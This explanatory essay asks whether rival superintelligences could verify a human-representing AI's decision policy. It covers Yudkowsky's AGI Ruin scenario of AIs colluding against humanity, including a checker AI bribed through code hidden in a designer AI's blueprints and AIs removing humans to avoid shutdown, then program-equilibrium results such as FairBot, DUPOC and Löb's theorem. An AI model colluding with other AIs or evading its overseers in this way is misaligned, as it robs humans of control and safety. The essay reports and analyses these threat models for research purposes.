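# Could rival superintelligences verify what a human-aligned AI will do? Source code, proofs and attestation

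## Why a human-aligned AI would need to be predictable to other superintelligences

A superintelligence is an AI system, so far hypothetical, that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. If several come to exist with different goals, they will have to deal with one another over resources and whether to fight for them. Some AI theorists expect that such systems could keep bargains with no court or police to enforce them. Each would examine the other's program, or build a good model of it, and work out in advance whether the other would keep its side. Humans could not bargain this way, because no human can follow a superintelligence's code. One proposed remedy is to have humanity represented by an AI that wants what humans want and whose choices the other superintelligences can predict. Whether they could predict its choices is still mostly a theoretical question, on which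 game theory and logic provide some clean results. Most of the difficulties come from neural networks and computer hardware.

### The coalition that leaves humans out

The best-known statement of the worry is in "AGI Ruin", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. In point 34, he imagines a world with humanity and 20 superintelligences that all have different goals. Yudkowsky thinks the obvious equilibrium is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity", because humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

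Point 35 uses the same reasoning to argue against a popular safety idea, playing AIs off against each other. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* explains the idea's appeal before arguing against it. AIs that don't share humanity's goals probably don't share each other's either, so an AI would seem to have no reason to conspire with the AI it supervises. Yudkowsky answers with an example in which one AI designs nanotechnology and secretly wants staples, while another checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer may not know what the checker wants, but it can still commit to giving half the universe to any agent that checks its designs and approves them. If the checker can verify this commitment, it gains half the universe by approving the designs. A human-level checker can't verify it, so making it the offer would be pointless. Yudkowsky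 adds a cruder version for readers who dislike the decision theory. The designer hides the code of a new superintelligence in its blueprint, and a superhuman checker can see from the code that the new system will divide the universe between the two of them.

In this story, the checker only has to verify one conditional promise, and it learns nothing about staples. Whether that would be enough in general is disputed (see "Whether rivals must verify the AI's values or only its policy"). Yudkowsky also doesn't require anyone to hand over exact source code, since he allows for AIs that reason about probability distributions over each other's code.

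Yudkowsky described this weaker requirement in comments on an essay about applying superintelligence without collusion by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. In his scenario, the AIs cooperate because each can model a spread of possible thought processes in the others, not because their goals are similar. In his view, humans can't join the coalition because they can't model the AIs well enough. If they could, he added, they wouldn't need an elaborate arrangement of several AIs. They could negotiate with a single AI or, better, build one that they knew would cooperate with them.

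*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) speculates that AIs may be much better at modelling each other than humans are at modelling them. It compares humans to kindergartners: teachers draw on a century of other teachers' experience with small children, while the children have had about a year to figure out teachers. It also suggests that AIs might exchange neural representations directly, without first reducing a messy concept to a word. But AIs may differ from one another far more than people do, which would make them harder for each other to predict. A program can also copy itself to another machine and renege on an agreement, which is harder for a person with a body.

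### Doubts about the coalition

Drexler did not accept the argument. In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, he objects first to the word "superintelligences", which he says makes intelligence sound like "a thing, like a mind, rather than a property". He prefers to speak of systems that perform tasks at a superintelligent level, many of which would not be minds with plans of their own. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) had already traced the usual picture, a mind inside a rational agent that pursues a goal, to an abstraction that theorists first developed as an idealised model of human decision makers. He instead recommends "open agencies", in which many AI systems play different roles in a task under human guidance.

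Drexler also disputed the logic. He claimed that some arrangements of very capable systems would not collude, and pointing out that other arrangements would collude doesn't refute this. Yudkowsky conceded that he had no formal proof and that some set of 20 superintelligences must exist in which one defects on the rest, but he doubted that people could find such a set by training neural networks in the time available. So the two were partly arguing about different things. If Drexler is right, careful developers could avoid ever creating the coalition in point 34, but that would not help anyone deal with unified, goal-directed superintelligences if somebody less careful built them.

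Another commenter in the thread questioned the alliance itself, arguing that if the AIs' goals are more or less random, they have no more reason to ally with each other than with humans, as long as humans have some power to offer. On this view, two agents that each want to rebuild the galaxy in their own way are in a zero-sum game, and any coalition between them lasts only until one can overpower the other.

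It is a mistake to call this game zero-sum. Suppose an AI gets 1 if it ends up with the universe and 0 if it doesn't. The two AIs' payoffs add up to 1 if either wins, but to 0 if humans shut both down or a war destroys both. A strictly competitive game can't have an outcome that is worse for both players than another, and this one does. Two AIs facing a shutdown would each rather get rid of the humans and toss a coin for the universe, a reply that Yudkowsky endorsed. The objector answered that the outcome where nobody wins is very unlikely, and that humans are one more player with whom either AI might side. But this doesn't address Yudkowsky's actual reason, which is that membership in the coalition depends on being able to model the other members, not on having similar goals. The objector's remark about time seems to me much harder to answer.

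 An AI that keeps a bargain while the two sides are evenly matched may not keep it afterwards.

### Sending a representative

The same commenter came close to proposing the remedy. If AIs can model one another's thinking, perhaps with the help of zero-knowledge proofs (cryptographic methods that show a statement is true without revealing anything else), they can find out which other AIs have goals closest to their own. Even one AI with partly human-friendly goals might then form a coalition that is somewhat friendly to humans.

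A *representative* is an AI that acts on humanity's behalf in dealings with other superintelligences, and the humans it acts for are its *principals*. A *rival* is a superintelligence with its own goals that must decide whether to cooperate with the representative. The proposal requires only that the rival find a bargain with the representative worth keeping, even if it doesn't care about humans or resemble the representative.

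Everything that follows assumes that such a representative exists, that it can reason about rivals roughly as well as they can reason about it, and that it has something they want or could harm them. The first assumption is enormous, and most of "AGI Ruin" argues that people are not on course to build such an AI. But making that assumption isolates a separate problem. Even a perfectly aligned representative would be of limited use in negotiations if its rivals couldn't tell what it was going to do.

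### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard model of that problem is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice, and they never meet again. Cooperating might mean handing over a promised share of resources, and defecting might mean keeping it or attacking. The table gives the representative's payoff first and the rival's second.

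| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Representative cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Representative defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the rival cooperates, the representative earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the rival defects, the representative earns 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Either way, the representative earns 1 more by defecting, and the same is true for the rival. So if each player chooses the option that earns it more, both defect and get 0, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

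People usually escape the prisoner's dilemma through repeated dealings, reputation or law, all of which punish a defector later. A superintelligence that betrayed another might avoid punishment, because a successful betrayal could leave the victim unable to retaliate. The one-shot version of the dilemma is therefore the right one to worry about, even though it looks artificial.

The representative's good character can't reassure the rival either. *Alignment* means pursuing what the principals want, and in this table betraying a cooperative rival gets the principals 3, while honesty gets them 2. A representative devoted only to humanity therefore has the same incentive to betray as any other. The rival wants to know the representative's *decision policy*, the rule that determines what an agent does in each situation it may face, including how it responds to each kind of counterpart. Two AIs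 with identical goals can have different policies. One might break a promise whenever that helps its principals, while the other keeps promises to anyone who keeps theirs.

### When one choice depends on another

The argument for defection assumed that the rival's move stays the same whatever the representative does. Drop that assumption. Let *p* be the probability that the rival cooperates if the representative's policy is to cooperate with it, and *q* the probability that the rival cooperates if the representative's policy is to defect. The representative's expected payoffs are then:

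- from cooperating, 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1
- from defecting, 3*q*

Cooperating earns more on average than defecting when *p* − *q* is greater than 1/3. A rival that cooperates 90% of the time whatever the representative does has *p* = *q* = 0.9, so defecting earns 2.7 on average and cooperating earns only 1.7. If the rival instead reads the representative's policy without error and does the same, *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, so cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 0.

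The same arithmetic makes Yudkowsky's point 34 precise. If a human can't tell a superintelligence's cooperative policies from its treacherous ones, the human's choice can't depend on which kind it adopts. The gap is therefore zero, and the superintelligence does better by defecting. This is true even if it can predict the human perfectly, because nothing it plans changes what the human does. A representative that can read rivals solves half of the problem, but the rivals must also be able to read the representative.

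Game theorists study the clearest case as a *program game*. Each player submits a computer program, each program receives the other's source code as input, and the programs then choose the moves. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both get 2. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets 0 at best. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*. Cooperation here doesn't require repeated play, kindness, or unusual views about rational choice. The players only have to choose their programs knowing that the other program will read them.

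Readable code doesn't guarantee this outcome, though. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither designer can score above 0 against the other. A program that always cooperates is perfectly predictable, but a rival that reads it will defect and collect 3. So the representative needs a policy that is legible and conditional. Ideally it is *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates while its opponent defects. The text-comparing program is unexploitable but brittle, because one extra space in the opponent's code turns cooperation into defection. The code of two superintelligences from different developers would never match letter for letter. Programs that search for a proof of what the opponent will do are meant to avoid this problem. They are covered in "Cooperation by proof about another program's source code".

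### Four things to verify

In a program game, each player receives the other's true code, and the rules guarantee that this code makes the move. No one guarantees this outside the game, so "verifying the AI" means answering four separate questions.

The principals could publish the code of a scrupulous representative and run a different one. The rival could not then predict what the running system will do, even if it understood the published code perfectly. It needs *attestation*, evidence that an outsider can check about which system is running or what property it has. Secure hardware is the usual candidate for supplying it.

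A rival that has the right code still doesn't necessarily know what the AI will do. It may be able to prove what a short program will do, or simulate it, but a modern neural network consists largely of an enormous set of numbers that no programmer wrote as rules. The rival would have to work out the AI's policy from those numbers, or at least reliably predict what the AI will do in the one situation the rival cares about.

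The rival may read the representative's policy perfectly and defect anyway. The representative therefore also has to check whether the rival would have acted differently had it found a different policy, which is again the gap between *p* and *q*. If the rival has already decided, or can't distinguish the policies that matter, the representative has no reason to cooperate.

An accurate report of an AI's current policy is of little use to a rival if the policy changes before the AI has to keep its side of a bargain. The humans it represents might retrain or overrule it, so the control they want for safety gives the rival a reason for doubt. The AI might also change itself. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an AGI could have reason to rewrite its own goals to get better at cooperating, bargaining, promising, threatening and resisting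 blackmail. This works only if other agents can observe those goals at least in part. But an AI that rewrites its goals to become trustworthy has shown that it can change them, so the rival needs some reason to think it won't do so again once the rival has kept its own side.

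## Cooperation by proof about another program's source code

A rival that has the representative's true source code can try to prove mathematically what the representative will do. Two programs that each search for such a proof about the other can end up cooperating even if their code looks nothing alike. For programs of a few lines, logicians can often work out the result exactly.

### Cooperating only with copies

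*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the previous section's simplest cooperative program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, to work by Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave the subject its name. Tennenholtz started from John von Neumann's idea that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read.

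Two copies are in equilibrium, but even harmless changes to the code end their cooperation. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that the two programs will defect if they differ only in a comment, which the computer ignores, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, liken a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A designer could add a list of approved opponents, but would have to work out in advance that each one will cooperate. A representative will meet rivals whose code its designers have never seen, so the copy-only program is useless to it unless both sides agree to hand the decision to a single program they write together.

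Tennenholtz nevertheless used programs of this kind to prove a "folk theorem", game theorists' term for a theorem about which outcomes can be equilibria. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) restates the result: players can reach any feasible payoffs in equilibrium, provided that each gets more than its minimax payoff. That is the lowest payoff to which an opponent can hold a player who responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 0, because a player who defects gets at least 0, and an opponent who always defects prevents it from getting more. So any feasible terms that give both players more than 0 can be an equilibrium. Each program plays its agreed part if the opponent's code is the agreed code, and otherwise defects.

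The terms needn't be fair. Suppose the rival's program always cooperates with its agreed counterpart, while the representative's program cooperates at random half the time. The representative then averages 2.5 and the rival 0.5. The rival still has no reason to change its program, because any change would leave it with 0 at most. The theorem shows that a wide range of bargains could hold, but it doesn't help in choosing among them.

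Tennenholtz limited the players to simple programs without loops. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* extends the theorem to programs in general and discounts each player's payoff according to computing time, which becomes a concern when programs have to prove things.

### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues replaced text comparison with reasoning. Their program *FairBot* reads the opponent's source code and looks for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with FairBot. If such a proof exists, FairBot cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms can describe software because logicians can give every program and every proof its own number, which makes "This program outputs C on that input" a statement about numbers.

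Two simple opponents show how FairBot works. CooperateBot ignores the other program's code and always cooperates. Its cooperation is easy to prove, so FairBot cooperates with it. DefectBot always defects, so there is no proof that it cooperates, and FairBot defects.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This outcome is harder to guess, because each cooperates only after finding a proof that the other will, and neither contains code that makes it cooperate first. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, over several talks, what would happen in a version of this case. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% wrongly predicted that the proof search would run out and the program would defect.

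### Löb's theorem, step by step

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The notation □C means "there is a proof of C". Löb's theorem is that if a proof system can prove □C → C ("if there is a proof of C, then C is true"), then it can prove C.

Critch points out that a system that could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true" would also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with no mathematics about the problem itself. This is surprising because proofs are supposed to establish truths, so one might expect a good proof system to be able to prove □C → C for every statement C.

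Suppose two FairBots play each other, and let C be the statement that both cooperate. If C has a proof, then each FairBot can prove that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and C is true. This implication follows from the two programs' source code, so the proof system proves □C → C. By Löb's theorem, it also proves C.

The proof of Löb's theorem itself follows, for the case of the FairBots and along the lines that Critch and colleagues sketch:

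1. Construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then both programs cooperate". In symbols, Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → C). Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves.
2. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. Then □Ψ → C has one too, because Ψ is equivalent to it. □Ψ also has a proof, because checking a proof is a computation that the system can write out. Joining the two gives a proof of C. So □Ψ → □C. Nothing here depends on what the programs do.
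3. The programs' code guarantees □C → C. Together with step 2, this gives □Ψ → C.
4. Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → C, so steps 1 to 3 amount to a proof of Ψ.
5. Since Ψ has a proof, □Ψ is true, and step 3 gives C. Both programs cooperate.

The argument above uses only what each FairBot does once it has found a proof, and doesn't trace the search. The self-reference in Ψ replaces the infinite regress people expect, in which one program proves that the other proves that the first proves, and so on.

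Critch and colleagues offer a human analogy in which two institutions inspect each other thoroughly and sign a document predicting that both will cooperate. The document has no means of enforcement, but each institution already has a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will, so the prediction comes true when they read it.

Mutual defection would have been just as consistent as mutual cooperation. The result is cooperation because FairBot acts only on a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so a proof that both will defect would not affect its choice.

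The two programs don't have to be identical. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The code guarantees □B → A and □A → B. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so if "A and B" is provable, it is true, and Löb's theorem again shows that both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues conclude that FairBots written in different programming languages will cooperate. Their axioms can also differ, as long as the two systems share a core strong enough for the argument. A FairBot whose axioms include "Peano Arithmetic is consistent" will cooperate with one whose axioms include "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent".

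### Programs that stop searching

As defined so far, FairBot can't run on a computer, because no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. A real program needs a *proof budget*, the maximum length of proof it will search for. Critch studied FairBot with a budget of *k* characters, and Critch and colleagues later named this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It checks every string of up to *k* characters and cooperates if one of them is a valid proof that the opponent will cooperate with it.

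The argument above could fail because of the limit on proof length. Step 2 turned a proof of Ψ into a proof that Ψ has a proof, which takes more characters. If the final proof is longer than *k* characters, DUPOC never finds it.

Critch's main theorem deals with this. Let p(*k*) be a statement about programs with budget *k*, such as "two copies of DUPOC with budget *k* cooperate", and let □ₖ mean "there is a proof of at most *k* characters". If the system can prove that □ₖp(*k*) → p(*k*) for all large *k*, then it can prove p(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. A single general proof covers all these budgets, and applying it to a particular budget only requires writing in the number *k*. A budget of a trillion characters takes 40 binary digits to write down. The proof that DUPOC needs therefore grows much more slowly than the budget, and it fits within the budget once *k* is large enough.

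Two DUPOCs with large budgets therefore cooperate, even if their budgets differ. Critch proved that the same is true of any two programs that each cooperate when they find a proof that the other will, provided that both budgets are large enough and the search allows for the length of the opponent's code.

With a very small budget, such as ten characters, DUPOC defects against everyone, because even a proof that CooperateBot cooperates wouldn't fit. Critch and colleagues estimate that a fully rigorous proof of a fact this simple should fit in a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages.

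### Why DUPOC can't be exploited

The proof that DUPOC is unexploitable takes two lines:

- If DUPOC cooperates, it has found a proof that its opponent cooperates with it.
- A sound proof system proves only true statements, so the opponent does cooperate.

This holds at every budget and against every opponent, including one far more intelligent than whoever wrote DUPOC, because intelligence can't make a false statement provable in a sound system. In principle, humans with a trustworthy proof checker could therefore deal with a superintelligence without understanding it. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's point 34, since someone would still have to put a superintelligence's policy into a form for which such proofs exist. It does make the human disadvantage more specific, because checking a proof is mechanical and the hard part is getting one.

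DUPOC's code also doesn't refer to payoffs or goals. It would behave the same way if the payoffs changed, or if the AI running it were devoted to paperclips instead of humanity. The rival proves only what the program outputs on one input, not the reason for that output.

Against a DUPOC with a large enough budget, a player gets 2 by submitting a program whose cooperation has a short proof, and at most 0 by submitting any other program. In the terms of the previous section, the gap between *p* and *q* is 1, the largest it can be. A program that cooperates in a way DUPOC can't prove gets −1, the worst payoff in the table. Critch and colleagues describe this as rewarding *legible* cooperation, and warn that DUPOC won't reward opponents made of "spaghetti code" that it can't analyse efficiently.

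### PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues' one complaint about FairBot was that it cooperates with CooperateBot, earning 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting against an opponent that would never retaliate. Their improved program, *PrudentBot*, cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot. The second proof shows that the opponent's cooperation is conditional.

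The test requires stronger axioms than those of Peano Arithmetic. To cooperate with FairBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot does so because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano Arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so ruling out that proof would establish Peano Arithmetic's consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says it can't prove. PrudentBot therefore runs this one check with the extra axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. It is then unexploitable, cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

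A rival running PrudentBot would exploit a representative that cooperated unconditionally. Being trustworthy wouldn't protect the representative, because PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its counterpart would defect against a defector.

### Outcomes that people guess wrong

Critch and colleagues wrote their paper largely to show how unreliable intuition is here. Their favourite contrast is between DUPOC and its mirror image, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which looks for a proof that the opponent will defect and cooperates if it finds none. By the same two-line argument from soundness, CUPOD never defects against an opponent that cooperates. It therefore seems nicer than DUPOC, and readers tend to expect, wrongly, that two CUPODs will cooperate more readily than two DUPOCs.

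Two CUPODs with large budgets defect against each other. Löb's theorem applies to any statement that would become true if someone proved it, and here that statement is "both defect". Critch and colleagues draw a lesson for institutions that are about to become transparent. If they get along only because neither understands the other, and each would defect on learning that the other will, then transparency can cause the breakdown that both feared. Such institutions should therefore switch to a DUPOC-like policy beforehand, according to Critch and colleagues.

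Another of their programs, CIMCIC, looks for a proof of a weaker claim, that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. Two CIMCICs cooperate, again by Löb's theorem, rather than getting stuck at "I will if you will", and a CIMCIC also cooperates with a DUPOC. Oesterheld later showed that, ignoring limits on proof length, FairBot, CIMCIC, a slightly modified PrudentBot and a program that simulates its opponent all cooperate with one another. This is reassuring for a representative, which can't dictate which robust program a rival adopts. Any of the four and the copy-only program still defect against each other. The four also don't recover all of Tennenholtz's folk theorem for games with any number of players.

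The method can also work when the opponent's behaviour is uncertain. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q* itself. Two of these programs cooperate with each other with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 90% when *q* is 0.95. They still need a rigorous proof of the probability, and a good statistical estimate isn't enough.

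### Checking the theory by machine

Results this counterintuitive are easy to get wrong by hand. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the theory in Lean 4, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only after a small trusted component has checked every step. The formalization is about 159,000 lines long, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it in roughly two months. Lean checks every proof, so the proofs are no less reliable because an AI wrote them. Likewise, a rival that receives a proof from a representative can check it without trusting its author.

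About 96,000 of those lines deal with a single assumption in Löb's argument, that the system can verify its own proofs in a reasonable number of characters. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this number is proportional to the length of the proof being verified. Duclaux and colleagues proved a much weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, for a specific system based on Peano Arithmetic. This is enough because the argument only requires verifying proofs that are tiny compared with the budget.

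The exercise also revealed a mistake in the 2022 paper about DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. Critch and colleagues presented it as an "easy" example and said that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues showed that, with a large enough budget, DIMCID defects against every program. In logic, "if I cooperate, then you defect" is automatically true when "I cooperate" is false. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, and Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists.

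Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD and that CUPOD would cooperate, but they couldn't prove it. The two programs look like mirror images with C and D swapped, but this wasn't enough to show that they take opposite actions, because the proof checker didn't treat C and D symmetrically. Duclaux and colleagues designed a proof system that does. Its axioms make one action stand for 0 and the other for 1 without fixing which is which, so swapping the two throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. A program and its mirror image therefore always take opposite actions against each other. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, DUPOC must defect and CUPOD must cooperate. This is true at every budget, though the proof covers only systems with this symmetry.

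The table gives the outcomes for large budgets, with the row program's action first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C |
| CUPOD | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D |

A representative that cooperated unless it found proof that its rival would defect, as CUPOD does, would get −1 against DUPOC, while DUPOC got 3. Giving both sides more computing power wouldn't help. DUPOC defects because it finds no proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD cooperates because it finds no proof that DUPOC defects. CUPOD does cooperate and DUPOC does defect, but neither program can prove what the other will do within its computing limit.

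### Proving that a search failed

In that match, each program acts as it does only because its search failed, and proving that a search failed can take a longer proof than the search itself allows. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that looks for a proof, at most *k* characters long, that it defects when it plays itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be of a false statement. So it defects, but any proof of this must be longer than *k* characters, or the search would have found it.

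Nobody knows how much longer in general. Duclaux and colleagues tie the question to an unsolved problem in logic about how many characters a system needs to prove that it has no contradiction of length *n* or less. As far as they know, it is an open question whether about *n* characters are enough. Their main catalogue of twelve programs gives 78 pairings, including each program paired with itself. They settled 69 and traced the other 9 to this problem.

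One open case should worry anyone designing a representative. In it, a program cooperates with everybody except CUPOD. It searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD and cooperates if it finds none, so it certainly cooperates with DUPOC. But DUPOC has to prove this within its own budget, which means proving that a search with the same budget will fail. DUPOC may therefore defect against a program that was always going to cooperate. A simpler program that compared its opponent's source code directly with CUPOD's would probably avoid the problem, so two programs that do the same thing can differ in how easily a rival can prove what they do.

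PrudentBot has the same problem, since its DefectBot test concerns a search that fails. Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to carry over to programs with budgets, given the right parameters, but Critch and colleagues were less sure. Duclaux and colleagues constructed a PrudentBot with a budget, but whether it cooperates with itself or with DUPOC depends on the unsolved problem. Their version uses the same budget for both of its searches. Giving the DefectBot test a much larger budget seems the natural substitute for PrudentBot's extra axiom, and might work. Until someone proves that it does, the case for PrudentBot depends on programs that no computer can run.

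Fallback positions raise a similar difficulty. Critch and colleagues consider a game with a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. A sensible program would first search for a proof of mutual cooperation, then for a proof of mutual defection, and encroach only if both searches fail. They left open how to write such a program with bounded searches, because the second search has to take account of the failure of the first. Real negotiators routinely rely on fallbacks, so a theory that handles only a single yes-or-no deal is some way from covering a bargain between superintelligences.

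### What a representative would need

The two sides would have to agree on what their code means. They can use different languages and even different axioms, but both need a formal account of what each program does when it runs, and a sound proof system. They also have to define cooperation. In these models, a program cooperates by outputting a single letter. For an agreement over resources, someone would have to specify formally which outputs count as keeping it, and if that specification were wrong, even a perfect proof would not show that the agreement will be kept. Even the Lean version of the theory depends on ten definitions that a reader has to check by eye.

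The reasoning may not need to be formal logic. Critch and colleagues argue that the results require only that an agent can represent computable functions, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and refer to those derivations and the resources they take. They expect generally intelligent systems to have these abilities. That is plausible, but nobody has proved the corresponding theorem for a system that learns its beliefs from data.

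The budget also has to be large enough. The theorems prove that such a budget exists but don't give its size. Trying strings in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues consider this search impractical to run and instead established their outcomes by proving theorems about the programs. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search doesn't matter to the theorem. If the right proof comes first, two DUPOCs finish in a fraction of a second. They conjectured that a pair using existing proof software could reach cooperation on an ordinary retail computer. A representative could therefore send a proof along with its code, and the rival could check the proof in time roughly proportional to the proof's length. If the budget is too small, DUPOC misses a deal it could have made, but it is never the only one to cooperate.

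The most demanding requirement is that short proofs about the representative's code must exist. Everything proved so far concerns programs that fit on a page and were written to be easy for others to analyse. A representative built from a large neural network would be nothing like that (see "Reading a policy from a neural network, or building one that can be read"). Even if it were certain to cooperate, there might be no proof of this short enough for any rival to find, and DUPOC would then defect against it, as it does against DefectBot.

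## Cooperation by simulating the other program

A rival that can't prove anything about a neural network can still run it and see what it does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives this as a reason to prefer simulation to proof when a program is hard to interpret.

The obvious program runs the opponent's code, with its own code as the input, and copies the opponent's choice. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, as it should. But if both players submit it, neither program ever makes a choice, because each simulation starts another and can't finish until that one does. FairBot avoids getting stuck in a similar loop because a proof can describe the loop without running it.

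### Ending the loop with a coin toss

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) uses randomness to avoid the infinite loop. Its program, the ε-grounded Fair Bot, cooperates with a small probability ε (epsilon) without looking at the opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each run in the chain has a chance ε of being the last, so the chain ends with probability 1. The innermost run cooperates and each run outside it copies that move, so both programs always cooperate in the real game.

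Suppose instead that the opponent cooperates with probability *x*, whether or not it is in a simulation. The bot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*x*. In the first section's payoff table, a player gains 3 if the other cooperates and pays 1 for cooperating itself. The opponent's expected payoff is therefore

3[ε + (1 − ε)*x*] − *x* = 3ε + *x*(2 − 3ε).

If ε is below 2/3, this rises with *x*, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. The first section's condition gives the same threshold. The bot cooperates with probability 1 if the opponent's policy is to cooperate and with probability ε if it is to defect. The gap, 1 − ε, is greater than 1/3 when ε is below 2/3.

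The bot is slightly exploitable, because it sometimes cooperates with a program that always defects. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chain of simulations longer. When two of these bots meet, the average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε.

| ε | Constant defector earns | Bot earns against it | Constant cooperator earns | Average simulations when two bots meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 1 |
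| 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 2 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 2 | 99 |

With ε at 0.1, the chain is ten runs long on average, counting the real one.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. His program plays a one-shot game, so it uses simulations in place of earlier rounds. Each simulation corresponds to looking back one round, and the coin toss corresponds to the first round. He shows how to turn other strategies for repeated games into programs in the same way, as long as the strategies depend only on the opponent's last move.

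Like FairBot, the bot cooperates with CooperateBot even though it could exploit it. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) raised this as a weakness. Oesterheld replied that exploiting CooperateBot may be less safe than it looks, because the opponent might have drawn its program at random from a list that starts with CooperateBot. The second program on the list cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third checks how they treat the second, and so on. A program that defects against CooperateBot would then lose the second program's cooperation. Oesterheld conceded that in an actual tournament most unconditional cooperators would be badly written programs, and that exploiting them would usually be the better choice.

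The bot also has no easy way to check whether an opponent would still cooperate if the bot defected. It could run the opponent against a modified version of itself that defects, but that version is a different program, and the opponent may react to the change in the code.

### Three or more players

Yudkowsky's point 34 involves 20 superintelligences, so a method that works only for pairs would be of little use to a representative. With three players, Oesterheld's program may never finish. If each program tosses its coin and, with probability 1 − ε, simulates both of the others, an average of 2(1 − ε) simulations start at the first level, 4(1 − ε)² at the second, and so on. With ε at 0.1, each level has on average 1.8 times as many simulations as the last, and the probability that the whole tree finishes is ε/(1 − ε), or about 11%.

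Simulating one randomly chosen player sometimes works, but not if the program has to know whom to punish. If it simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may have defected first, or may only be punishing player 3 for defecting in a deeper simulation.

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer keep the simulations from running forever by coordinating when they stop. All the programs read the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each counts the numbers before the first one below ε and treats this count as the number of rounds already played. If the count is zero, the program acts at once. Otherwise it runs everyone's program, including its own, on the same list with some numbers removed from the front. This puts the simulated programs in earlier rounds, and since they all read the same list, they all stop at the same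 number. The program can then check the whole history to find who defected first.

Cooper and colleagues prove that when programs share this randomness, a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's holds for any number of players, without requiring identical code. But the programs have to store the results of their simulations. Otherwise they keep repeating the same simulations, and for small ε their expected running time is infinite, even though they still finish with probability 1.

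Without shared randomness, the programs can't reach some of the outcomes that the theorem allows. Cooper and colleagues' example is a game with three pirates and 30 gold pieces. Each pirate gets 10 if all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing, unless both of the others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9.

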